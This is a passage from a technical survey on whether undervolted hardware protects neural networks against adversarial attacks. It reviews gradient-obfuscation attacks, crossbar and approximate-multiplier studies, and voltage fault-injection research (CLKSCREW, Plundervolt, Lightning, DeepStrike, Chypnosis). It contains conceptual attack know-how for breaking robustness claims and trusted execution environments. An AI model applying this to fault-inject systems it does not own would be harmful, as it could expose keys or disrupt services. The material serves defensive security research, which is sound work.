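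Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, often because the network includes a step with no usable slope, such as rounding. Stochastic gradients change from run to run because the network or its input varies at random. Vanishing or exploding gradients shrink to almost nothing or become extremely large in very long computations. Undervolting could cause shattered and stochastic gradients, since a flipped bit makes a value jump and random faults differ between runs.

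Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations that were said to be robust to white-box attacks but had no mathematical proof of it. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks that stayed within each defence's own threat model broke six of the seven completely and one partly. Accuracy under attack fell to 0% for four of the seven, and to 5% and 9% for two more. The two defences without obfuscated gradients both trained the network on adversarial examples and kept accuracies of 47% and 15%.

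The same study lists five warning signs that an attack has failed because of a bad gradient:

1. One-step attacks do better than iterative ones. An iterative attack should be at least as strong, so it has probably become stuck.
2. Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones, although the white-box attacker knows more.
3. Attacks fail on some inputs even with no limit on the size of the change. Such an attacker could replace the whole image, so success should reach 100%.
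4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
5. Allowing a larger change does not raise the success rate.

The second sign appeared in the tests of *SecureVolt*, where the white-box attacker often did slightly worse than the black-box one.

### Averaging over noise and approximating the gradient

Expectation over transformation, or EOT, deals with stochastic gradients. Let z be the random part of a single run, f the network and L the loss. The attacker wants the gradient of the average loss, and can estimate it from n runs:

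∇ₓ E[ L(f(x, z), y) ] = E[ ∇ₓ L(f(x, z), y) ] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓ L(f(x, zᵢ), y)

The equality holds because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. The attacker runs the network n times on the same image and averages the gradients, which shrinks the random part by a factor of √n. Suppose the true gradient for one pixel is 1 and each run adds noise of typical size 3. A single run gives the correct sign 63% of the time, and an average over 25 runs gives it 95% of the time. That is usually enough for the most common form of PGD, which uses only the sign. The attacker needs to run the network repeatedly with the same kind of noise, but doesn't need to predict any particular fault.

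Athalye and colleagues get around shattered gradients by approximating the backward pass. Calculating a gradient takes a forward pass, which produces the network's output, and a backward pass, which works out layer by layer how that output depends on the input. If a layer has no usable derivative, the attacker keeps it in the forward pass but replaces it in the backward pass with a smooth function that gives nearly the same output. In the simplest case, the layer barely changes its input, and the attacker treats its derivative as 1. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps.

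When Athalye and colleagues used the smooth replacement in both the forward and backward passes, the attack became much weaker or failed. So an attacker gains from running the real layer, even if they cannot differentiate it. If the layer's errors come from hardware, the attacker can run the forward pass on the chip and calculate the backward pass as if the arithmetic were exact.

### Why passing the five-sign test proves little

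Athalye and colleagues warned that their five signs might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat the absence of all five as evidence that a defence was sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) give parametric noise injection as a counterexample. This defence adds random noise to a network's weights or intermediate values and learns the strength of the noise during training. It had shown none of the five signs.

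Popovic and colleagues adversarially trained networks with and without the noise. On 100 ImageNet classes, a ResNet-50 without noise kept 65.4% accuracy under PGD, and one version with noise kept 70.3%. When the attacker averaged the gradient over 25 runs, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 62.7%, below that of the network without noise. When the attacker was allowed to change the images twice as much, the three figures were, in the same order, 50.9%, 60.6% and 44.5%. All 16 noisy networks in the study, including six transformers, followed this pattern.

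Popovic and colleagues recommend adding EOT to the checklist, but they caution that even EOT may not reveal every obfuscated gradient. Their experiment also illustrates that a noisy defence needs to beat the same network without noise. A noisy network that keeps 62.7% accuracy under attack looks robust on its own, but no longer does when compared with the noiseless version.

### Crossbars and the value of a matching copy

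Hardware noise has had a similar test on crossbars, grids of non-volatile memory devices that store a network's weights and multiply by them using electric currents. The inputs set the voltages Vᵢ on the rows, each device's conductance Gᵢⱼ represents a weight, and the currents add up along each column:

Iⱼ = Σᵢ Vᵢ Gᵢⱼ

Resistance in the wires and surrounding circuits distorts the sums that a crossbar computes. In *On the Intrinsic Robustness of NVM Crossbars Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020), Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues simulated three crossbar designs with average errors of 7%, 14% and 26%. On the design with the largest errors, accuracy on ordinary images fell from 92.4% to 88.3% for CIFAR-10 and from 71.4% to 55.5% for CIFAR-100.

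They compared an attacker who built the attack on an exact digital network and knew nothing of the crossbar with one who used a hardware-in-the-loop attack. In the white-box version of the hardware-in-the-loop attack, the attacker ran the forward pass on the simulated crossbar and calculated derivatives as if the arithmetic were exact. In the black-box version, the attacker collected the crossbar's outputs and trained substitute networks on them. The table gives accuracy under attack for the design with 26% error and shows the largest change to any pixel in brackets.

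| Images and attack | Exact network | Crossbar, attacker unaware of it | Crossbar, attacker has a matching one |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, white-box (1/255) | 19.6% | 55.0% | 28.8% |
| CIFAR-10, white-box (2/255) | 0.5% | 17.2% | 1.9% |
| CIFAR-100, white-box (1/255) | 5.8% | 28.5% | 9.7% |
| ImageNet, white-box (1/255) | 0.4% | 10.3% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10, black-box (4/255) | 18.9% | 30.4% | 1.3% |
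| CIFAR-100, black-box (4/255) | 9.9% | 12.6% | 2.2% |

In the first row, the crossbar's advantage over the exact network shrinks from 35 points to 9 once the white-box attacker has the hardware. On ImageNet, it shrinks from 10 points to less than half a point. The black-box attacker pushes the crossbar's accuracy well below the exact network's. Roy and colleagues conclude that the errors still give some protection against a fully informed white-box attacker. Part of that protection may come from the approximate derivatives, which make the attack weaker than it could be.

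Roy and colleagues also compared the crossbars with three software defences against attackers unaware of the defence. In the setting of the table's first row, reducing the input image to 4-bit precision kept 55.3% accuracy, almost the same as the crossbar. Stochastic activation pruning, which sets randomly chosen intermediate values to zero, kept 64.3%. Random padding, which resizes and pads the image at random, kept 44.3% on ImageNet. Pruning and padding both beat the crossbar by a wide margin, but Athalye and colleagues had already reduced these two defences to 0% with adapted attacks, although they allowed a larger change to the image. The good scores against an unaware attacker therefore did not show how well either defence would hold up against an adapted attack.

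An attacker with the wrong hardware can do worse than one with none. When the attacker prepared images on the crossbar with 26% error and the defender used the one with 7%, accuracy was 43.5%, compared with 17.6% under the unaware attacker. Against the design with 14% error, using the mismatched crossbar helped the attacker, lowering accuracy from 46.1% to 31.8%. An attacker can try both methods and keep the better one, so the defender should assume an accuracy of 17.6% in the first case and 31.8% in the second. Roy and colleagues suggest that differences between individual chips may make attacks transfer even less well.

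Three of the same four researchers worked on a follow-up, *On Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks on NVM Crossbars* (Tao, Roy and colleagues, 2021), which combined crossbars with training on adversarial examples. The crossbar raised accuracy under white-box attack by 5 to 10 points when the attacker's changes were larger than those used in training. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary images by about twice as much as it did for normally trained networks. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that hardware-in-the-loop attacks had greatly reduced the earlier gains, but they tested only attackers who were unaware of the crossbar.

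*Efficiency-driven Hardware Optimization for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks* has a similar gap, because its tests of low-voltage memory left the memory errors out of the attacker's gradient. Its crossbar tests did include PGD attacks built on the simulated hardware. These lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by 67 to 74 points, even when no pixel changed by more than 2/255, so at most a third of the images can still have been classified correctly.

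Simulation also limits how hard researchers can attack their own defences. Roy and colleagues allowed one query-based attack 1,000 queries on the exact network but only 30 on the simulated crossbar, because the simulation was slow. Thirty queries were still enough to remove the crossbar's advantage. On CIFAR-10, the crossbar's accuracy was 66.6%, compared with 67.5% for the exact network under an attack of the same size. Someone with a physical chip could make far more queries.

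### Approximate multipliers

*Defensive Approximation*, which proposes building slightly inaccurate multipliers into a chip, tests the defence against a fully informed attacker. The multiplier uses a simplified adding circuit that ignores carried digits. Its errors depend only on the numbers being multiplied, so the attacker has no random noise to average out.

Attacks built on an exact network succeeded against the approximate one 1% to 28% of the time on MNIST and 12% to 38% of the time on CIFAR-10. An informed attacker with no limit on the change will always succeed eventually, so for this attacker the researchers measured how large a change the attack needed. The average straight-line distance between the original and altered images rose by 1.23 for the C&W attack and by 5.12 for DeepFool, another attack that searches for small changes. The smaller increase is the safer guide because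 an attacker can choose the method. The evidence is also thin, because simulating the multiplier took five to six days for each adversarial example and the researchers tried only these two attacks, on a limited number of digits.

They attribute the robustness to the network's higher confidence. The multiplier usually returns a value further from zero than the correct product, and the share of images with a gap of more than 0.8 between the top two probabilities rose from under 20% to 74.5%. Higher confidence does not necessarily make a network harder to fool. If two labels have scores of 2 and 1, the first gets a probability of 73%. Doubling both scores raises it to 88%, but every image keeps the same label and stays just as close to a wrong one. But the gradient of the loss can shrink, and an attack may then fail for the reasons Athalye and colleagues describe. If the multiplier inflates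 all the scores by a similar factor, part of the measured robustness may come from this effect.

Siddique and Hoque (2021) later tested whether other approximate multipliers also protect a network. In *Is Approximation Universally Defensive Against Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks?*, they put eight of them into a LeNet-5 classifier. Their attacker built images on the exact network and did not know about the approximation, which should have favoured the defence. One attack, which lowers the contrast of the image, reduced an approximate network's accuracy by 53 points and the exact network's by 0.06. A mild PGD attack reduced another approximate network's accuracy by 23 points and the exact network's by 1. In general, networks whose multipliers had larger average errors were less accurate and less robust.

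*Exploring DNN Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks Using Approximate Multipliers* (Askarizadeh, Farahmand and colleagues, 2024) reports that, across six multiplier designs and three networks, accuracy under attack ranged from 12 percentage points higher to 30 points lower than with exact arithmetic. The gains on LeNet-5 were 1.5625 points, which is exactly one image in 64. The losses quoted for that network are multiples of the same number, so each gain may represent a single image. Askarizadeh and colleagues call their attacks white-box but do not say whether the gradients came from the exact or the approximate network.

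Whether inexact arithmetic protects a network therefore depends on the circuit, the network and the attack, so an undervolted chip would need its own tests.

### A physical object as the key

Kerckhoffs's principle allows a secret key, and Cappelli, Ohana and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness by Design through Analog Computing and Synthetic Gradients*, argue that hidden physical parameters can protect a network even when the attacker knows the method. Most of them worked at LightOn, the company that offers the optical co-processor they tested. The device sends light through a scattering material, which multiplies the input x by a fixed random matrix U, and then measures the intensity:

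m = |Ux|²

The statistical distribution of the matrix entries is public, but nobody knows the entries' values. An attacker who takes over the host computer cannot read them from its memory, because they exist only in the material.

An attacker with direct access to the device can estimate the matrix from its responses. With about 10,000 inputs and 100,000 outputs, the fastest known method takes 72 minutes to reach an error of 32% and 19 hours to reach 8%, because halving the error takes four times as long. The time grows roughly in proportion to the number of entries, so recovering the largest matrix the device supports, a million by a million, with 8% error would take a little over two years. Storing that matrix would take about 8 terabytes. The owner can switch to a new random matrix before the attacker finishes, and then needs to retrain only the last part of the network.

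Cappelli and colleagues placed the device inside a VGG-16 network and tested it against an attacker who knew everything except the matrix. Accuracy under PGD was 20 to 40 points higher than for the ordinary network. Approximating the backward pass with a different random matrix worked no better than bypassing the device when calculating gradients. But an attacker who had spent 19 hours on a smaller matrix would have a much closer substitute, and Nasr and colleagues would not regard that delay as security.

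A black-box attacker doesn't need to know the matrix. In tests with a simulated device, the best attack used up to 15,000 queries and succeeded on 70% of CIFAR-10 images and 76% of CIFAR-100 images, compared with 100% on the ordinary network. The hidden matrix therefore makes attacks harder. An undervolted chip's error profile is also a hidden physical trait, but the chip's owner cannot change it at will, whereas the matrix can be replaced.

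### Noise that comes with a proof

Randomised smoothing also relies on noise, yet it can guarantee robustness against every attack within a certain limit. The defender makes many copies of an image, adds fresh random noise to each, classifies them all and reports the most common label. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter gave the standard proof in 2019. It assumes that the noise in each pixel follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the most common label has a probability of at least p, and p is greater than ½, then no change smaller than

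R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

in straight-line distance can alter that label. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.

The proof works because changing the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies without altering its shape. The clouds around two nearby images overlap so much that no classifier can give a label a high probability on one and a low probability on the other. If the attacker moves the image by a distance d, the label's probability can fall from p to no lower than

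Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

which stays above ½ as long as d is less than R. Nothing in this argument depends on the network or the attack. The guarantee therefore holds even if the attacker knows the weights and the noise distribution and averages over any number of runs.

The defender has to estimate p from samples, and a useful guarantee needs many of them. If all n noisy copies receive the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.001^(1/n). Ten copies give p ≥ 0.501, so R is almost zero. A hundred copies give p ≥ 0.933 and R = 1.5σ, and 100,000 give R = 3.8σ.

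A proof like this would apply to an undervolted chip only if the defender knew the distribution of that particular chip's errors at its current temperature. The errors would also have to be independent from run to run, because an error that recurs every time adds nothing to the sample.

The need for overlap is harder to meet. Smoothing changes every pixel, so the same noisy copy could have come from either of two nearby images, but timing faults change only some of the products. Even on the higher reading of the best fault rate in *SecureVolt*, about 95% of the outputs in a wide layer would still be exact, and most of those exact values would differ between the two images, so the distributions would hardly overlap. Faults also depend on the numbers being multiplied, so an attacker who changes the image also changes the noise.

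Repeated runs would also use up the energy saving. Majumdar and colleagues measured about 70% of normal energy use for one undervolted pass, so a hundred passes would use about as much energy as 70 ordinary ones. A designer could instead add known noise to the image and run the smoothed network undervolted. The proof would still hold if the faults depended only on the noisy image and on chance. But the guarantee would come from the added noise, and the low voltage would only reduce energy use.

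## The case for treating supply voltage as an attack surface

In the tests described so far, the attacker changes only the image, and the voltage stays where the defender set it. Hardware-security researchers have good reason to doubt that the voltage will stay fixed in practice, because software can change the supply voltage of most modern chips, and a circuit can disturb the voltage of any other circuit that shares its power supply. On this view, a threat model should include every way an attacker can change the voltage, either directly or through shared power wiring.

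The evidence comes from attacks on chips that normally run without errors, and none of these attacks targeted an undervolting defence. They do show who can change a chip's voltage, what the attacker needs to know and how much damage follows. The answers depend largely on whether the attacker controls the power-management software, rents part of the same chip or has physical access to the device.

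### Attackers who control the power-management software

Processors and GPUs use dynamic voltage and frequency scaling, which lowers their voltage and clock speed when they are lightly loaded and raises them when they are busy. An operating system driver usually requests both settings. If the hardware accepts any combination, software can cause timing faults by requesting a clock speed that is too fast for the voltage.

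Before trusted execution environments (TEEs), letting the operating system set a processor's voltage seemed harmless, because whoever controlled the operating system already controlled every program that ran on it. A TEE, such as TrustZone on Arm processors or SGX on Intel processors, is a protected area of a processor that is meant to stay secure even if the operating system is hostile. The operating system cannot read what happens inside the TEE, but on many processors it could still set the voltage and clock speed at which the TEE ran.

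*Lightning* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes how researchers exploited this gap. In 2017 Tang, Sethumadhavan and Stolfo presented CLKSCREW, which broke TrustZone by raising the clock speed from software. In 2019 VoltJockey caused faults by lowering the voltage instead, first on Arm processors and then on Intel's. In 2020 two other groups presented Plundervolt and V0LTpwn, which also lowered the voltage of Intel processors from software. These attackers needed privileged control of the machine's software but no bug in the protected program. They could not look inside the TEE, but they could make it compute wrongly, which is especially dangerous in cryptography because a few wrong outputs may reveal a secret key.

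Intel responded by letting machine owners lock the software interface to the voltage, but attackers may have another route on servers. Chen and Oswald (2023), in *PMFault*, studied server boards on which a separate management controller, used by administrators to repair or restart the server remotely, can send commands to the processor's voltage regulator. Weaknesses in the controller's software let an attacker lower the processor's voltage and break SGX's guarantees again, despite Intel's fix. An attacker could also destroy the processor by raising the voltage. A defender who has locked the voltage control in the operating system therefore still has to check what else on the board can reach the regulator.

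### *Lightning* and neural networks on GPUs

*Lightning* applies the same idea to neural networks on a cloud GPU. Cloud providers use a program called a hypervisor to split a physical machine into virtual machines for different customers. Qiu and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the hypervisor, either as the provider or as another customer who has taken it over. A security layer stops the attacker from reading the victim's memory, including the memory on the GPU. But the attacker still controls the GPU's driver through the hypervisor, and can use the driver to cause brief faults while the victim's network runs.

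Faults at random moments did little harm, so Qiu and colleagues ranked the network's intermediate values by the average rise in loss from flipping one of their bits, and timed the faults to hit up to ten of the most sensitive. One version of the attack ranks the values for a particular input. The other ranks them over the whole training set, so the attacker need not know which input the victim is processing. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, on the GPU on which they also tested random faults.

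| Network and images | Normal accuracy | Loss from random faults | Loss from guided faults, input unknown | Loss from guided faults, input known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 98.2% | 4.2 | 71.9 | 78.3 |
| AlexNet, MNIST | 98.7% | 1.9 | 64.7 | 72.4 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 97.6% | 3.5 | 61.6 | 66.5 |
| MobileNet, Yale faces | 98.8% | 6.8 | 63.0 | 72.7 |

Across all three GPUs and both versions of the attack, accuracy fell by 64.5 points on average. Knowing the input increased the drop by only about 6 points. On LeNet-5, the attack turned one digit into another of the attacker's choice in 67.9% of attempts. Qiu and colleagues put the success rate of the best adversarial examples at about 98%. That rate is higher because someone who alters an image can adjust every pixel and try many times, whereas a fault has to strike at the right moment of a single run.

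These figures depend on an attacker who knows more than the threat model suggests. Qiu and colleagues write that the attacker "has no way to touch the weights and model structures" of the victim. Yet the ranking requires someone to run that network many times with different bits flipped and compare the losses. The researchers also tuned the timing of the faults by measuring how far accuracy fell. Both accounts can be true if the attacker has a separate copy of the network, perhaps because the victim uses a published model, and rehearses on a GPU of the same type. The isolation would then prevent tampering with the model but not keep it secret. The large losses in the table therefore require an attacker with white-box knowledge, matching hardware and control of the voltage. The column for random faults better shows what an attacker can achieve with control of the voltage alone.

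*Lightning* also shows why a limit on the attacker's voltage, similar to the limit ε on changes to an image, would have to cover the combination of voltage and clock speed. The attacker can cause faults while keeping both within the manufacturer's permitted ranges if the hardware doesn't check that they match. A narrower range of settings helped only a little. On the GPU with the least room for adjustment, LeNet-5 still fell to 30.4% accuracy when the attacker knew the input, compared with 19.9% on the GPU in the table.

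The researchers tested on a modest scale, with three inexpensive consumer GPUs. They imitated a cloud on desktop and laptop computers, using software containers in place of customers' virtual machines. The networks were small, and the Yale face dataset contains only 165 photographs.

The main evidence for data-centre GPUs is *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (Wang and Oswald, 2024), a survey of designs that extend trusted execution environments to GPUs. In many of the research prototypes, the part of the driver that sets voltage and clock speed lies outside the protected code, so a hostile operating system could still use it. NVIDIA's H100, introduced in 2022, is a commercial GPU with such protection. According to Wang and Oswald, it can resist basic physical attacks on its memory and on its connection to the processor, but NVIDIA's white paper gives little detail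 on how the chip manages voltage. Customers therefore cannot tell from the white paper whether NVIDIA's threat model covers voltage. Wang and Oswald think an attacker might be able to change the H100's voltage, but they do not know whether the resulting faults would noticeably harm a neural network or expose a key.

### How one circuit lowers its neighbour's voltage

A co-tenant is another customer whose workload runs on the same physical chip. On an FPGA, two customers could each configure their own region, with no connection between their circuits and no access to each other's data. They would still share the power wiring. A regulator on the board supplies a voltage V₀, but the circuits receive less than that because the wiring has a resistance R and an inductance L, which opposes changes in current. If the chip draws a current I, the voltage at the circuits is roughly

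V = V₀ − R·I − L·(dI/dt)

where dI/dt is how fast the current rises. A neighbour can therefore lower the voltage for everyone by drawing a large current, and can lower it further for a moment by starting to draw that current suddenly. Capacitors on the board and in the chip supply short bursts of current and soften the second effect, but they hold only so much charge.

Suppose the resistance R is half a milliohm, the inductance L is 10 picohenries, and a neighbour's circuit raises its current by 20 amperes in 10 nanoseconds. The voltage drops by 10 millivolts across the resistance and by another 20 across the inductance while the current is rising. Real values differ between boards, and the capacitors would absorb part of the dip. Still, the total of 30 millivolts equals the full width of the critical region that Salami and colleagues measured on their FPGAs. The neighbour never sends the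 regulator a command, so locking the voltage controls would not prevent such a dip.

*Neighbors From Hell* (Boutros, Hall and colleagues, 2020) tested voltage attacks on a large Intel FPGA. The victim and the attacker had separate regions, each a little under half of the chip, and the researchers first filled the victim's region with simple test circuits that record timing faults. The attacker caused faults at clock speeds that Intel's design software had declared safe, even though those speeds included a safety margin. Without an attacker, the longest paths had on average 13% more time than they needed. Keeping the two regions apart reduced the number of faults but did not prevent them. At full strength, the most familiar kind of attacking circuit crashed the board, and the researchers had to switch the server off and on again.

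Cloud providers already scan customers' designs for that kind of circuit, which uses loops of logic that switch as fast as possible. Boutros and colleagues showed that an attacker doesn't need such loops. Their other two circuits relied on clock gating, a common way to save power by stopping the clock in parts of a chip that have no work. When the clock starts again, a large block of circuitry begins to switch all at once and the current jumps. These circuits were almost as effective as the looped kind or more so, and a conventional scan would pass them because all their parts are legitimate. An honest customer who uses clock gating aggressively could also cause faults in a neighbour's circuit by accident, which a threat model limited to hostile neighbours would miss.

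### What a neighbour can observe and damage

A neighbour can also measure the shared voltage. In *DeepStrike* (Luo, Gongye and colleagues, 2021), the attacker has no details of the victim's model and sees neither its inputs nor its outputs. The attacker's region contains a small sensor that times a signal through a chain of gates. Gates slow down when the voltage falls, so the reading follows the voltage of the whole chip. In a preliminary test, three layers of a neural network produced visibly different traces, with quiet intervals between them. An attacker can use such traces to recognise when a particular layer is running and cause faults only then.

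An undervolting defence cannot rely on keeping its exact voltage secret if another customer on the chip has such a sensor, even if that customer never causes a fault. The sensor needs calibration, however, to turn its reading into millivolts.

Luo and colleagues attacked a small digit classifier, while Boutros and colleagues attacked test circuits and then a larger image classifier. Gerber (2025) ran a third test for a master's thesis at Utah State University, *Adversarial Voltage Transients in Multi-Tenant FPGA Environments*. The test used the ZCU104, the same board model on which Majumdar and colleagues tested their undervolting defence.

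| Study | FPGA | Network under attack | Effect on its answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boutros and colleagues | Intel Stratix 10 | MobileNet-V1, ImageNet | No loss of accuracy at the safe clock speed |
| Luo and colleagues | Xilinx PYNQ-Z1 board | LeNet-5, MNIST | Accuracy, normally 96.2%, fell by up to 14% |
| Gerber | Xilinx ZCU104 board | YOLOv3 object detector and an MNIST digit classifier | Answers stayed identical until the board crashed |

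On the Stratix 10, the attack did not reduce the network's accuracy at safe speeds, although the same kind of attack had broken the test circuits at such speeds. A network can tolerate faults that a test circuit records as failures. Boutros and colleagues ran 50,000 images at a range of clock speeds and found that at some speeds the network's raw scores changed but its accuracy did not. Without an attacker, the accelerator could run 27% to 31% faster than its safe speed before accuracy suffered. The strongest attack reduced this margin to 18%. Beyond that point accuracy fell steeply, and at still higher speeds the control logic began to fail, so the accelerator could not finish the test.

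An undervolting defence lowers the voltage until faults occur, so it starts without this headroom. The Stratix 10 result is therefore weak evidence of how such a defence would perform beside the same neighbour.

The attacker in *DeepStrike* did more damage, though mainly in one layer. Thousands of brief strikes on the second convolution layer caused the largest loss of accuracy, while the same number of strikes at random moments caused much less. Luo and colleagues attribute that layer's weakness partly to the chip's multiplier blocks, which often run at twice the speed of the surrounding circuits and so have a smaller timing margin. In a separate test of these blocks, nearly every operation gave a wrong result at the highest attack strength. Some errors followed no pattern, while others were the correct answer to the previous input because the new answer had arrived one step late. A late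 product can often leave a long sum almost unchanged, since it is still added at the next step. This may be why strikes on the first fully connected layer reduced accuracy less than strikes on the convolution layer, although the fully connected layer ran for longer.

*DeepStrike* shows that a neighbour can lower a model's accuracy without knowing any details of the model. Its worst case still left more than four in five answers correct, compared with one in five under *Lightning*, whose attacker effectively had the model. These results don't show that guidance alone explains the difference, because the two studies also used different chips, networks and accelerators, and MNIST is a far easier task than ImageNet.

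On the ZCU104, Gerber tried to corrupt a network's answers with a circuit that used at most 5% of the board's programmable logic. The attack either left every bit of the output unchanged or crashed the entire board. The board usually kept running for a few seconds before it crashed, and its answers during that time were unchanged. Gerber thinks the voltage regulator detected an abnormal voltage and shut off the supply, as regulators of this type can, but did not prove it.

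The board's layout made the crash worse. The ZCU104 powers its programmable logic and embedded processor from the same supply, so a disturbance in one reaches the other. Majumdar and colleagues blamed the same layout for the crashes described earlier. A designer who wants to undervolt this board would have to deal with both problems, even if every customer behaves well.

### Attackers who hold the device

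An attacker with physical access to the board can bypass the software altogether. Wang and Oswald cite VoltPillager, a device that connects to the wires between an Intel processor and its voltage regulator and sends the regulator false commands. It gave an attacker precise control of the voltage and compromised SGX. They suggest the same attack might work on a GPU's circuit board, though they cite no test.

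Low voltage can also expose data that is already on the chip. In *Chypnosis*, Mitard, Monfared and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when an FPGA's core voltage drops very quickly to a level at which its circuits can no longer switch. The clock stops and the chip no longer responds, but its registers still hold their last contents. The chip loses those contents if the voltage falls further, and resumes work if it rises again. The crash region described earlier therefore includes a narrow band of voltages in which an unresponsive chip still holds its data.

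The attacker in *Chypnosis* needs physical access, control of the core supply, some knowledge of the clock speed and a similar chip to practise on. Reading the registers also takes laboratory equipment. One method shines a laser on the back of the silicon, and another sends radio waves into the power wiring and measures the reflections. Both need the data to stay unchanged for much longer than one clock cycle, so the attacker needs a way to stop the clock.

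Secure chips often carry sensors that erase secret data when the clock stops or the voltage falls. Mitard and colleagues tested two recent clock sensors. At least one of them, and probably both, detected that the clock had stopped, but neither could erase the data, because erasing a register requires a clock signal and a working circuit. The FPGA's built-in voltage alarm went off when the voltage fell slowly, but a faster drop froze the chip before the alarm had finished its measurement.

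With the chip frozen, the radio-wave method recovered the first byte of an encryption key, even though the circuit had split the key into three random parts to defeat such measurements. The researchers first took 20,000 practice measurements. The laser method could tell whether a register held a 0 or a 1, but it took about 35 minutes per register. At that pace, reading a neural network's weights one register at a time would take far too long. A key that decrypts a stored model is a more realistic target because it is only a few hundred bits long. Mitard and colleagues extracted only cryptographic data and tested only two boards, both with FPGAs from the same manufacturer and generation.

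An attacker may exploit an undervolting defence to extract secrets unrelated to image classification, rather than to cause a wrong label, if software or an exposed connector can lower the device's voltage. However, the drop in *Chypnosis* goes far below the critical region, so a regulator that can supply only the narrow range the defence needs could not freeze the chip by itself. The attacker would have to replace it, as the researchers did in the laser experiment because the board's own regulator could not go low enough.

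### How far defenders can discount the risk

The attack through a neighbour requires customers to share an FPGA. Researchers had long studied how to divide FPGAs, but cloud companies still rented them out whole when Gerber wrote in 2025. A provider can remove the risk by continuing to rent each chip to one customer at a time. Gerber also suggests a compromise in which customers may share a chip only if they use designs that the provider has written or checked, while anyone with a custom design rents a whole chip.

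Providers can also block the software route. Qiu and colleagues propose that the GPU accept only safe pairs of voltage and clock speed. They stress that the hardware must enforce this, because a hostile hypervisor could bypass a check in the driver.

Monitoring the supply is difficult. The voltage readings in Gerber's tests arrived ten times a second, but catching the dips reliably would take more than 100 million readings a second. Detectors inside the chip can react faster. Boutros and colleagues suggest spreading a few timing-fault detectors across the victim's region and slowing the clock when they detect faults, which would add less than 1% more circuitry. This remedy treats timing faults as a sign of attack, so a chip that makes such faults on purpose would need some way to distinguish its own faults from those an attacker causes.

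Defenders can also argue that neural networks tolerate faults. Random faults lowered the accuracy of the networks in *Lightning* by at most 6.8 points, and Wang and Oswald agree that large losses require precise control over when and where a fault occurs. This tolerance protects published models less, because an attacker can download the same weights and rehearse the attack. It also protects only accuracy. An attacker can stop a service without precise control, as the crashes on the Stratix 10 and the ZCU104 show.

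Perhaps the most serious objection is that people with this kind of access often have easier options. Someone who controls a phone's operating system can usually replace the classifier or change the label it reports, and someone who holds the phone can switch it off. Gerber cites Apruzzese and colleagues, who reviewed attacks on machine learning and concluded that real attackers prefer simple methods. If so, adding voltage to the threat model of an ordinary phone or car changes little, because an attacker who could reach the regulator could already defeat the system in simpler ways.

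The objection doesn't apply where other protections have blocked the easier attacks. In *Lightning*, the hypervisor controls the GPU's power but cannot read or alter the victim's memory. Another user of a shared FPGA has only the power wiring in common with the victim, and the owner of a locked device may have access to its power supply but not the keys inside it. In these cases, the voltage gives the attacker a capability that the rest of the system was built to deny, so a threat model that omits voltage overstates the protection.

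## The case for trusting undervolting only under protected control or during training

Designers can still use undervolting even if attackers can reach the supply voltage. One option is to block that access, for example by giving the defence a regulator that nothing else on the machine can control. Another is to undervolt the chip only while training the network and run the trained network at nominal voltage, so that the deployed device has no unusual setting to protect.

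### A malware detector that runs beside the malware

Protected control matters most when the attacker's code already runs on the defended machine. In *Stochastic-HMDs* (2023), Islam, Alouani and Khasawneh, who also proposed *SecureVolt*, described an undervolting defence for this situation. It protects a hardware malware detector (HMD), a small classifier that classifies running programs by how often they execute each kind of instruction. An HMD needs little enough computation to run all the time, and Microsoft's security software already uses a related detector built into Intel processors.

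The attacker writes malware and wants the detector to classify it as harmless. Islam and colleagues assume a black-box attacker who also doesn't know the chip's temperature or its manufacturing variation. The attacker submits programs, uses the verdicts to train a copy of the detector, then alters the malware, without changing what it does, until the copy accepts it. In an earlier version of the work (Islam, Alouani and Khasawneh, 2021), light alterations cut an ordinary detector's detection rate from about 92% to about 24%.

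The proposed defence runs the detector on an undervolted processor core, so the detector's verdict on a borderline program can change from run to run. The researchers divided 3,000 malicious and 600 harmless programs equally between training the detector, training the attacker's copy and testing. They also tried a stronger attacker who had the detector's own training data. The table shows how often each copy agreed with the detector and how often the altered malware evaded detection, both without faults and at an error rate of 10%.

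| Attacker's copy | Attacker's data | Agreement, no faults | Agreement, with faults | Malware that escapes, no faults | Malware that escapes, with faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Detector's own | 99% | 86% | 84% | 5.85% |
| Neural network | Separate | 99% | 75.5% | 81.2% | 4.17% |
| Logistic regression | Detector's own | 92% | 76% | 72% | 9.7% |
| Logistic regression | Separate | 92% | 71% | 70.5% | 4.32% |
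| Decision tree | Detector's own | 92% | 70% | 33% | 6.15% |
| Decision tree | Separate | 92% | 68% | 31.25% | 5.81% |

Islam and colleagues report detecting over 94% of evasive malware, which holds for four of their six rows of results. The lowest figure is 90.3%, against logistic regression, a much simpler model than a neural network. The detector lost about 2% of its accuracy on unaltered programs.

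The copies of the undervolted detector were poor. Five in six of the test programs were malware, and the unprotected detector of the 2021 version caught 92.6% of malware and wrongly flagged 7% of harmless programs, so it labelled about 78% of all programs as malware. If the undervolting faults left that share roughly unchanged, a copy that called every program malware would agree with the detector 78% of the time, more often than five of the six real copies did. Malware tuned to such copies had little chance of escaping detection. The test doesn't show how an attacker with a better copy would do.

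The faults themselves came from software that flipped bits in the results of arithmetic operations. Islam and colleagues did measure real faults, on an undervolted Intel laptop processor, and at the voltage they chart no bit of a product failed more than about 0.06% of the time. As in *SecureVolt*, the sign bit and the eight lowest bits never failed, which leaves 55 that could. Even if all 55 failed at the highest rate and never in the same product, only

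55 × 0.06% = 3.3%

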